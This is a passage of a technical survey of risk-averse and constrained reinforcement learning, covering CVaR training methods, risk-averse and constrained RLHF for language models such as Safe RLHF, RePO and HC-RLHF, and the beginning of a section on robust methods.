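$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

Suppose 25% of runs tie for the worst outcome, the risk level is 5% and a batch has 400 runs. Each batch will have about 100 tied runs, and the policy starts to learn only if a batch has fewer than about 20. The probability of this happening in a million updates is below one in ten million. Training on the mean doesn't get stuck like this, because a single success in a batch makes the actions that led to it more likely.

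### Three ways to use the other runs

Greenberg and colleagues address the two faults separately. To avoid blindness, they start training at a risk level of 1, the plain mean, and gradually tighten it to the target, so the policy learns to reach the goal before it learns to do so safely. To reduce waste, they add a sampler that learns which simulator settings lead to low returns and generates them more often, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance which situations are dangerous. They reweight the runs to compensate for the changed sampling. They prove that drawing runs directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, enough to make up for the discarded data.

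The combination beat the standard CVaR gradient on both CVaR and the mean in the maze, a driving task and a task of allocating servers to user requests. In the driving task, a policy trained on the mean had an accident, one trained with the standard CVaR gradient kept too far from the car in front, and one trained with the new method kept a safe distance. However, the sampler needs control over the environment. A simulator allows this, and a company that collects driving data can choose which roads and hours to record, but many systems have no such controls.

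Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that caution matters only in some situations. On an empty motorway, a careful driver and an average-maximising driver behave the same. They build the policy as a mixture:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi^{n}$ is an ordinary policy that maximises the mean, and it can learn from every run collected so far. The CVaR gradient trains only the adjustable policy $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$, which sets how much influence $\pi'$ has in situation $s$. In the paper's version of the maze, the two routes differ mainly in the first move, and after training $w$ was high only near the start.

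The mixture found the safe route in this maze, where the plain CVaR gradient failed. It also worked on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that earned equal rewards for moving in either direction but received additional random rewards on one side. Robots trained with the mixture moved away from the random side, while those trained with the plain CVaR gradient barely moved from their starting point. However, the ordinary policy can keep the mixture from learning the best policy for CVaR. *Return Capping* includes a test in which a simulated spacecraft earns an extra 70 points, plus a large random amount, for landing on the right. The best policy for the mean lands on the right and the best for CVaR lands on the left, but the mixture learned to land on the right.

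Return capping keeps every run but replaces any return above a cap $C$ with $C$, then trains on the mean of the capped returns. This works because of the threshold formula. For a fixed threshold, $\eta-\max(\eta-Z,0)$ equals $\min(Z,\eta)$, so minimising the average shortfall below $\eta$ is the same as maximising the average of returns capped at $\eta$. The cap has to be the $\alpha$-quantile of the policy with the best CVaR. Of A and B, B has the better CVaR, and its $\alpha$-quantile is 90. With returns capped at 90, A averages 84.1 and B averages 90, so training favours B. With a cap of 100, training favours A, which averages 94 because the cap no longer lowers any returns.

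Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so after each update the algorithm moves its cap part of the way towards the current policy's $\alpha$-quantile. It also keeps the cap at or above a chosen minimum, which prevents the ties that cause blindness. The capped return is spread over the steps of the run, so a policy receives its usual rewards until its total reaches the cap and nothing for any return above the cap.

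The experiments compared return capping with the plain CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, which applies a widely used and more stable form of policy gradient to only the worst runs. One task was a harder version of the guarded maze, without the 32-point limit on step penalties. The table shows the outcome of six training runs per method at a 5% risk level.

| Method | Learned the safe route | Learned the shortcut | Never reached the target |
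|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In another task, a betting game, the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximises the mean, but it leaves the player with 1,024 tokens in 26% of games and nothing in the rest. At a risk level of 20%, the plain CVaR gradient learned not to bet, while return capping learned to make moderate bets that gain tokens even in bad games. On a navigation task with unpredictable roads, return capping and CVaR-PPO performed about equally well, except that CVaR-PPO failed to reach the goal in two of eight runs.

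The results depend on the minimum cap, and the theoretically correct value is not always the best one. In both mazes, starting from that value led the policy to the shortcut, which is simpler to learn, and a much lower minimum worked better. The spacecraft task needed a minimum derived from an already trained policy, which took another 400,000 simulation steps. These are small simulated tasks, designed so that the cautious policy differs clearly from the one that maximises the average. The methods may gain less where the two policies are similar.

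### When later choices conflict with the original target

A CVaR target for the whole run can conflict with the choices that look best partway through. Suppose 10% of runs hit trouble, and the rest score at least 50 whatever the policy does. A policy in trouble can stop and score 0, or press on for a 90% chance of scoring 10 and a 10% chance of scoring −50. At the start of the run, the worst 10% of outcomes are the runs that hit trouble, so the 10% CVaR is their average score, which is 0 for stopping and 4 for pressing on. But if the policy recalculates the 10% CVaR once it is in trouble, it gets 0 for stopping and −50 for pressing on. It will then stop, even though the original plan anticipated this situation and called for pressing on.

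A plan that maximises the CVaR of the total return (static CVaR) from the start may not maximise it from a later point, a problem called time inconsistency. The plain mean doesn't have this problem, so standard algorithms can maximise it by working backwards from the end one step at a time. With static CVaR, the best policy may also depend on the past. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), which deals with route planning for planetary rovers, attributes this to CVaR's dependence on the total cost a vehicle has accumulated. Two rovers at the same spot may need to act differently if one has already lost more time.

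One solution is to show the policy its running total and keep the original threshold throughout the run. The reward is then zero until the end, when the policy is penalised by the amount its total falls below the threshold. In the example, the right threshold is 10. Stopping leaves a shortfall of 10 and continuing leaves an average shortfall of 6, so the policy in trouble follows the original plan. *Return Capping* also gives its policies the running total.

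A second solution changes the risk level during the run. The runs in trouble make up the whole of the original 10% tail, so the risk level for them rises from 10% to 100%, and the policy should then maximise its mean outcome. Chow and colleagues based a planning algorithm on this kind of decomposition. However, Luo and colleagues report that later researchers found counterexamples in which the method fails when used to choose a policy.

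Iterated CVaR, also known as dynamic CVaR, no longer optimises the original target. It computes the CVaR of the last step, treats the result as the value of arriving there, takes the CVaR of those values one step earlier, and continues back to the start. This is consistent by construction, and in the example it always stops. But the caution compounds with each step. If each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of losing a point, the static 10% CVaR of the total is about −2.85. The iterated version is −10, the return if all ten steps go wrong, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Setting iterated CVaR to 10% therefore asks for far more protection than one might expect from that figure, and the amount depends on how many steps the designer divides the task into.

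Distributional reinforcement learning seems to offer an easier route. It learns the whole distribution of future returns for each action instead of only the mean, by applying the rule

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R+\gamma Z(S',A'),$$

which says that the return from here has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next situation. With the distribution available, a policy can pick whichever action has the best CVaR at each moment. The left-turning car of Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov used a version of this. Luo and colleagues cite a proof by counterexample, from Lim and Malik in 2022, that this rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor iterated CVaR. Lim and Malik proposed a version that tracks the running total. In Luo and colleagues' spacecraft task, neither version learned a reasonable policy at a risk level of 10%.

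Quantiles do split into steps, even though CVaR does not, and Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, take advantage of this. Let $q(s,\alpha,a)$ be the best achievable $\alpha$-quantile of the return after action $a$ in situation $s$. It satisfies

$$q(s,\alpha,a)=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',u,a')\big],$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. To apply the rule, the algorithm looks at the next situation $s'$, picks a quantile level at random and looks up the best value there. After many such draws, the $\alpha$-quantile of the results is the answer. Every step of every run can improve the estimate, including steps from successful runs.

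CVaR is the average of all quantiles below $\alpha$, so Luo and Delage write the objective as a mixture of CVaR and that average. The two terms are equal, so the objective doesn't change, but the quantile term supplies a training signal when the CVaR term has none. To keep the policy simple, they don't give it the running total, which makes the quantile term an approximation. In their experiments, the method learned much faster than the plain CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed the earlier remedies.

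### Risk-averse training of language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied Greenberg and colleagues' gradual tightening to RLHF. They first fine-tune a model on positive text so that it can already produce good answers. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model answers a batch of $B$ prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and the trainer updates the model on only the $B_0$ lowest-scoring ones. $B_0$ equals $B$ for the first $i_0$ rounds, then shrinks at a constant rate to $\alpha B$ late in training and stays there. In one setting they tried, with $\alpha=0.2$, the trainer uses every answer for the first 30 rounds and only the worst fifth by 95% of the way through training.

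They tested this mainly on GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters, and also on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In one task, the model completes a film review and should make it positive. In two others, it continues text from collections of toxic comments and should avoid toxicity. Separate classifiers score the results. The scores below are averages over the hardest prompts, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of well-written text, so lower is better.

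| Model and task | Score: RLHF | Score: risk-averse RLHF | Perplexity: RLHF | Perplexity: risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 | – | – |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 | 22.1 | 23.0 |

Risk-averse training did better on every task, but perplexity rose by 7% for GPT-2 and 4% for GPT-J. When Chaudhary and colleagues made training more risk-averse by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2, the average sentiment score rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6.

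The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The GPT-2 film-review scores come from three training runs per method, and the gap of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error. The GPT-J scores come from one run per method. The "tail" in these results is the set of prompts from reviews whose opening scored −2.5 or lower, and the table gives the average score of the answers to them, not the scores of the worst answers. A model could improve this average and still write something terrible once in a thousand attempts. The classifier can also give high scores to odd text. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved" and scored much higher than ordinary RLHF did, even though this praise clashes with the rest of the review.

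Liu and colleagues instead take the CVaR over the model's possible answers to each prompt, then average across prompts. This targets random variation among answers to the same prompt, while Chaudhary and colleagues' selection from a mixed batch tends to pick out difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues also argue that no single risk level suits every use. Medical advice calls for a small $\alpha$, but the same caution would make casual conversation or creative writing less helpful or less varied. They therefore train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can set it for each request.

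For each prompt in the batch, the algorithm draws a risk level $\alpha$ at random, and the model writes several answers at that level. A small second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for that prompt and risk level. The algorithm scores each answer with the CVaR formula $\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta-G,0)$, where $G$ is the reward after the KL penalty, and the policy gradient makes answers with high scores more likely. The threshold network is trained at the same time. At $\alpha=0.1$, every answer above the threshold pushes it up by one unit and every answer below pushes it down by nine. These pushes balance when a tenth of the answers are below the threshold, which puts it at the 10% quantile.

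The model needs to take $\alpha$ into account. Writing it into the prompt as text worked less well than changing the model's parameters directly. In the preferred design, the model stores five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and a small network converts $\alpha$ into a mixture of the five. On Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, this added 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

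The single model performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each risk level. Liu and colleagues also applied their threshold method to one risk level at a time, and in most cases it did better than Chaudhary and colleagues' method of selecting the lowest-scoring answers. This is probably because hard selection treats an answer just inside the tail the same as a disastrous one, while the threshold formula weights each answer by how far it falls short. The main experiments used the 70-million-parameter model, with further tests on models of 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

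### Hard questions and best attempts

Developers also train language models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO makes models overconfident on questions they can already solve and neglects those they can't.

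RiskPO addresses this with an objective that favours the lower tail. It groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle from 0 to 5. A CVaR of single answers would be useless here because the worst 20% of rewards are often all zeros, the same tie that stops learning in the guarded maze. The lowest 20% of bundle scores get extra weight, and scores between the 20% and 80% quantiles get normal weight. Above the 80% quantile, the training signal stops growing with the score. All the answers in a bundle share the same signal.

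With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.65% on six difficult mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. On the 2024 AIME competition papers, RiskPO scored 33.3% and DAPO 26.6%, a difference of two questions out of thirty. The team also trained a version that favours the highest scores instead of the lowest. On a set of easier questions, this version did better than the risk-averse one for the first 50 steps, but then levelled off at 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%.

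The bundles may matter as much as the weighting. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.25% with bundles of five but only 65.80% without bundling, below GRPO's 66.55%. How bundling helps isn't obvious. It provides no signal, on average, for questions the model always gets wrong, because the bundle's score doesn't depend on which wrong answer it contains. The gain has to come from questions the model occasionally solves, or from the extra randomness, which keeps the model trying a wider variety of answers. Ren and colleagues found that this variety collapsed early in training with GRPO and stayed much higher with RiskPO.

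Pass@K training also draws attention to hard questions, but for a different purpose. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts at a question is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $\rho$, then pass@K is $1-(1-\rho)^K$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, build on earlier work that derives its gradient:

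$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}K=K(1-\rho)^{K-1}\,\nabla_\theta\rho$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $K$ times the probability that the other $K-1$ attempts all fail. An attempt matters only if no other attempt succeeds. Across questions, this shifts training towards the hard ones, as RiskPO does. Within a question, the objective counts only the best attempt (the upper tail), so bad attempts are not penalised as long as one is good. A model that solves a question half the time already has a pass@8 of 99.6%, so pass@8 training does little to make it more reliable.

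Optimising for the best of several attempts is reasonable when a checker can pick out the correct answer and discard the rest, as with a mathematical proof. It is the wrong objective for an agent that acts in the world, because discarding a failed attempt doesn't restore a file it deleted.

*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes these objectives in terms of $F$, the probability that the model fails on a randomly chosen question. Training on the mean minimises the average of $F$, and pass@K training minimises the average of $F^K$. The paper's own method minimises the sum of the averages of $F, F^2,\dots,F^T$. Adding 1 to this sum gives the expected number of attempts until the first success, capped at $T+1$. The table shows how much weight each objective gives to improving a question when $K=T=8$.

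| Current success rate | Mean | Pass@8 | Sum of eight powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 1.2 |

The sum of powers strongly favours hard questions but still rewards improvement on questions that the model solves nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues found that it consistently outperformed strong existing methods across five mathematics benchmarks and several model sizes.

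## The case for capping the failure rate and maximising the average beneath the cap

A designer who can't say whether the penalty for a failure should be 600 points or 2,000 may still be able to say that no more than one run in 200 should fail. Regulators and engineers in aviation and other industries already set such targets. The third approach is to treat the target as a constraint and train for the highest average return among the policies that meet it.

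OpenAI argued for this approach when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can earn more than careful driving. Under a cap, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

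There is also no formula for converting a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the penalty is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried a range of penalties on an agent that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. Every penalty met the 90% requirement, and many left the agent good at navigating. But when the agent also had to stay out of lava, which interferes much more with reaching the goal, most combinations of penalties produced a policy that broke the rules or navigated poorly.

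### The constraint and its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, gives each run a cost $C$ as well as a return $Z$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the expected cost and $d$ is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. If a run costs 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the failure rate and $d$ caps it.

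Policy gradients can't handle a constraint directly, so the Lagrangian method turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda\ge0$, called the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$$

If an opponent sees the policy and then chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible, the policy with the highest resulting $L$ solves the constrained problem. When a policy breaches the cap, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising $\lambda$. When a policy meets the cap, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves $L=J(\pi)$.

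The method then reverses the order and fixes $\lambda$ first. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy maximises the average of $Z-\lambda C$, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Reversing the order gives the same answer if the trainer can mix policies at random and at least one policy meets the cap with room to spare. In practice, training alternates a policy-gradient step on $Z-\lambda C$ with the update

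$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\mu\,(\hat J_C-d)\},$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the average cost in the latest batch and $\mu$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaches the cap and falls otherwise.

Policies A (mean 94, failure rate 1%) and B (mean 90, no failures) from the earlier example can be combined to meet a 0.5% cap on failures. An operator who tosses a coin before each run to choose between them gets a failure rate of exactly 0.5% and a mean of 92. No other mix of the two meets the cap with a higher mean.

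If failure is measured in percentage points, $L$ is $94-0.5\lambda$ for A and $90+0.5\lambda$ for B. Training selects A when $\lambda$ is below 4 and B when it is above. At 4 they tie at 92, which is also the average for the best mix. The cap is in effect a penalty that adjusts itself, and here the multiplier is 4 points of average per percentage point of failure avoided, or 400 points per failure. Since the reward already scores a failure at −500, this brings the score to −900, the break-even point for A and B.

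But training with a fixed score for failure would not reliably produce the coin toss, because at −900 every mix of A and B has the same mean, and at any other score either A or B alone is best. The best policy under a cap may have to be random, although in a problem with finitely many situations and actions, one cap requires randomness in at most one situation. How often the operator tosses the coin also matters. If the operator tosses it once per user instead of once per run, the overall failure rate is still 0.5%, but half the users face a 1% risk and the others face none.

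Someone who prefers a fixed penalty per failure can object that the same cap implies different penalties in different settings. If A's successful runs scored 200 instead of 100, its mean would be 193, and the 0.5% cap would imply an extra penalty of 10,300 points per failure, although the failure itself would be no worse. The designer can at least read this penalty from the multiplier and loosen the cap if it seems absurd. A cap also adds no incentive to reduce failures further once the policy meets it. At a cap of 1% or more, for example, the multiplier is zero and training picks A.

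### Oscillation and breaches during training

The example also shows why multipliers oscillate. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and moves by 0.5 per round. Training picks A, which fails at twice the permitted rate, for the first eight rounds. Once the multiplier passes 4, training switches to B, the multiplier falls, and training returns to A. Over many rounds the average failure rate approaches 0.5%, but a trainer who stops at any one round has either A or B.

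*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this alternation part of the method. Each requirement has a target for accumulated reward and its own multiplier. The system runs the policy that suits the current multipliers, and after a set period it lowers the multiplier of any requirement whose reward exceeded its target. This is more useful for a machine that can keep changing its behaviour than for a language model released with fixed weights. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the Lagrangian guarantee holds only for an average over training rounds, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible.

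They propose a fixed penalty on only the excess above the cap:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)-\lambda\max\{J_C(\pi)-d,\,0\}$$

If a mix uses A for a fraction $w$ of runs, this objective is $90+4w-\lambda\max\{w-0.5,0\}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per percentage point. The best choice is $w=0.5$ for any $\lambda$ above 4, so the designer only needs to make the penalty large enough. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, Pandit and colleagues prove that a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the excess below $\epsilon$, though in practice they use a moderate fixed weight. Noisy estimates of the failure rate still switch the penalty on and off. If the true failure rate is exactly 0.5%, a batch of 1,000 runs contains five failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so many batches will exceed the cap by chance.

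In RLHF, the KL penalty makes the switching less abrupt. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, where $c$ is the cost of the answer, and this changes smoothly with $\lambda$. The multiplier can still overshoot because it adds up past breaches, so it is highest just as the policy comes back under the cap. The policy then becomes more cautious than necessary until the multiplier falls. A common remedy from control engineering is to base the multiplier on the current breach and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total.

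None of this keeps the policy under the cap while it is learning. These early breaches do no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning in a real factory can hit someone. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training, alongside the final policy's return and cost. They compared algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments, in which simulated robots incur a cost when they run into clutter. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty at every update to keep each intermediate policy close to the cap, performed poorly compared with simple Lagrangian methods. One long breach and many short ones can also produce the same average over training, so *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a separate metric to tell them apart.

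### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first major use of this approach on language models. Ordinary RLHF asks people which of two answers is better overall, so each person has to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* separated the two. Crowdworkers first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

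The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $r$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model $c$, which should give harmful answers a positive score and safe answers a negative one. The language model then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

by the Lagrangian method.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that had exposed new weaknesses. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness rating from human comparisons also rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model.

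The fresh data in each round probably account for part of this gain. To isolate the effect of the multiplier, the team trained with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more sacrificed one aim for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same best policy. The adjustable multiplier may therefore have done better because the fixed weights were too widely spaced, or because varying the penalty during training helps.

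Later methods keep the objective and change how or where they apply it. *Safe RLHF-V* extends it to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off as the language model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights. The paper also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. Dai and colleagues' constraint remains a standard test case, for example in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

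All of these methods need a sound measure of cost. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost function, where a mistake can also make a policy unsafe. They reply that developers can learn costs, like rewards, from human judgements, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building.

Pandit and colleagues found such mistakes in Safe RLHF's cost model. It rated an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the answer mentioned lock picking. They trace some errors to the rankings, because five answers to one prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons can therefore push a safe answer into the unsafe range just because another answer is safer. They replaced the cost model with a classifier that learns only from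 safe and unsafe labels and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time.

### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to score 0 or less, but they settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee safety for every possible answer. The main objection to Safe RLHF is that this limit lets safe answers offset harmful ones, which Chaudhary and colleagues gave as a reason for their risk-averse alternative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer scores −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a cap of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

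The problem also showed up in training. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already under the cap, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a constraint on average cost did not make the model any safer.

The cap can take other forms. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high cost, on CVaR, and on the expected cost in every situation. Suppose a model's answers score −10 in 99% of cases and +50 in the other 1%. The table shows how the model fares under four caps.

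| Cap on | Requirement | This model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | At most 0 | −9.4 | Passes |
| Probability of a harmful answer | At most 0.5% | 1% | Fails |
| 5% CVaR of cost | At most 0 | 2 | Fails |
| Every answer | At most 0 | Up to 50 | Fails |

A harmful answer would have to score above 990 before this model breached the cap on the average.

A trainer can cap the probability of a harmful answer by scoring harmful answers 1 and all others 0, then limiting the average score. With these scores, a very safe answer can't offset a harmful one. Pandit and colleagues use a classifier that comes close to this, because its scores lie between 0 and 1. They limit the average score rather than each answer's score because they expect a limit on every answer to make training brittle. A cap on probability still ignores how severe the harm is, as the failure rate does.

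A CVaR cap accounts for severity. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the constraint as $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$, where the average covers only the highest-cost fraction $\alpha$ of runs. The cap also limits how often costs exceed $d$. If the worst 5% of answers average 0 or less, no more than 5% can score above 0. Within that tail, however, low scores can still offset high ones. In the example, the 1% of harmful answers could score up to 40 and the model would still pass, because the other four percentage points of the worst 5% score −10.

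Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs with a method called RAD. It compares the model with its starting point at each quantile and requires a total improvement of at least $m$:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\}\,dq\ \ge\ m$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, and the weights $w(q)$ set how much each quantile counts. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a CVaR version. The formula leaves out any quantile at which the new model is worse, so with equal weights a model could satisfy it by improving ordinary answers while its worst answers deteriorated. The guarantee therefore holds only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that the amount by which quantiles get worse typically approaches zero late in training.

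On a three-billion-parameter model, the CVaR version gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before reinforcement learning. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's but its tail cost was lower, as expected from a method that targets the tail. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF. Four other versions matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness, and three of them were safe 96% of the time. A version that used a single quantile was safe only 88% of the time. These safety rates are based on the same cost model used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, a gap well within the variation between training runs.

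Peng and colleagues return to the original aim of making every answer safe. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max\{c,0\}$, so every safe answer has a cost of 0. The average of these costs is never negative, so no policy can bring it strictly below a cap of 0, and the usual justification for the Lagrangian method may fail. RePO therefore uses a penalty weight that can rise to a fixed ceiling but never falls. The table gives the share of safe answers.

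| Starting model | Judge | Safe RLHF | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 90.58% | 96.08% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 51.16% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Cost model | 76.74% | 91.46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 45.91% | 68.60% |

RePO was also more helpful than Safe RLHF on both models, according to the reward model's scores. But GPT-4 still judged 28% of the better model's answers unsafe on a different mix of prompts, so constraining every answer in training falls far short of guaranteeing that every answer in use will be safe.

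### Testing the cap before release

A model can meet a cap on its training prompts by luck and breach it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that limits this risk. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets aside some of the prompts. It trains on the rest under a stricter constraint, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the model is likely to pass later. It then measures the model's costs on the $n$ reserved prompts and releases the model only if

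$$\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\le d,$$

where $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs and $t$ depends on the required confidence. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. With 4,000 reserved prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence, the average has to be about 0.2 below the cap.

If the sample mean follows a normal distribution, HC-RLHF releases a model that breaches the cap with a probability of at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses. It released no such model in 30 trials with $\delta=10\%$. If the trials were independent, this would be just enough to rule out a true rate above 10% at the 95% level, but they reused data from the same pool. In a separate comparison at five limits, with one trial per method at each limit, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF met only the three loosest. GPT-4 judged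 HC-RLHF's answers more helpful in 55 of 100 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30.

The guarantee covers the average score, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, and adding 100 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a cap of 0 doesn't necessarily mark the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

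A developer could test the failure rate directly by counting harmful answers. About 600 answers in a row without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.5%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers. The judge also has to be accurate enough to measure rates this low. The cost model that Dai and colleagues built from all three rounds of data failed to match about 14% of the crowdworkers' safety labels, so its labels alone couldn't establish a failure rate of 0.5%, however many answers it checked.

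## The case for preparing for the worst environment or population in a stated range

Caps, penalties and CVaR address only failures that occur in training. If policy A fails in 1% of runs in a simulator and 2% on the road, it breaches a 1.5% cap on the road, however carefully the trainer enforced the cap in the simulator. Robust methods treat the training conditions as an estimate of the real ones. The designer states a range of environments or populations the policy might face, then trains it to perform as well as possible in the worst of them.

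The argument comes from operations research, where planners use past data to estimate the probability that each action leads to each result. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, objected that planners ignored errors in these estimates, even though these errors can seriously degrade performance. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that the best policy may be very sensitive to these probabilities.

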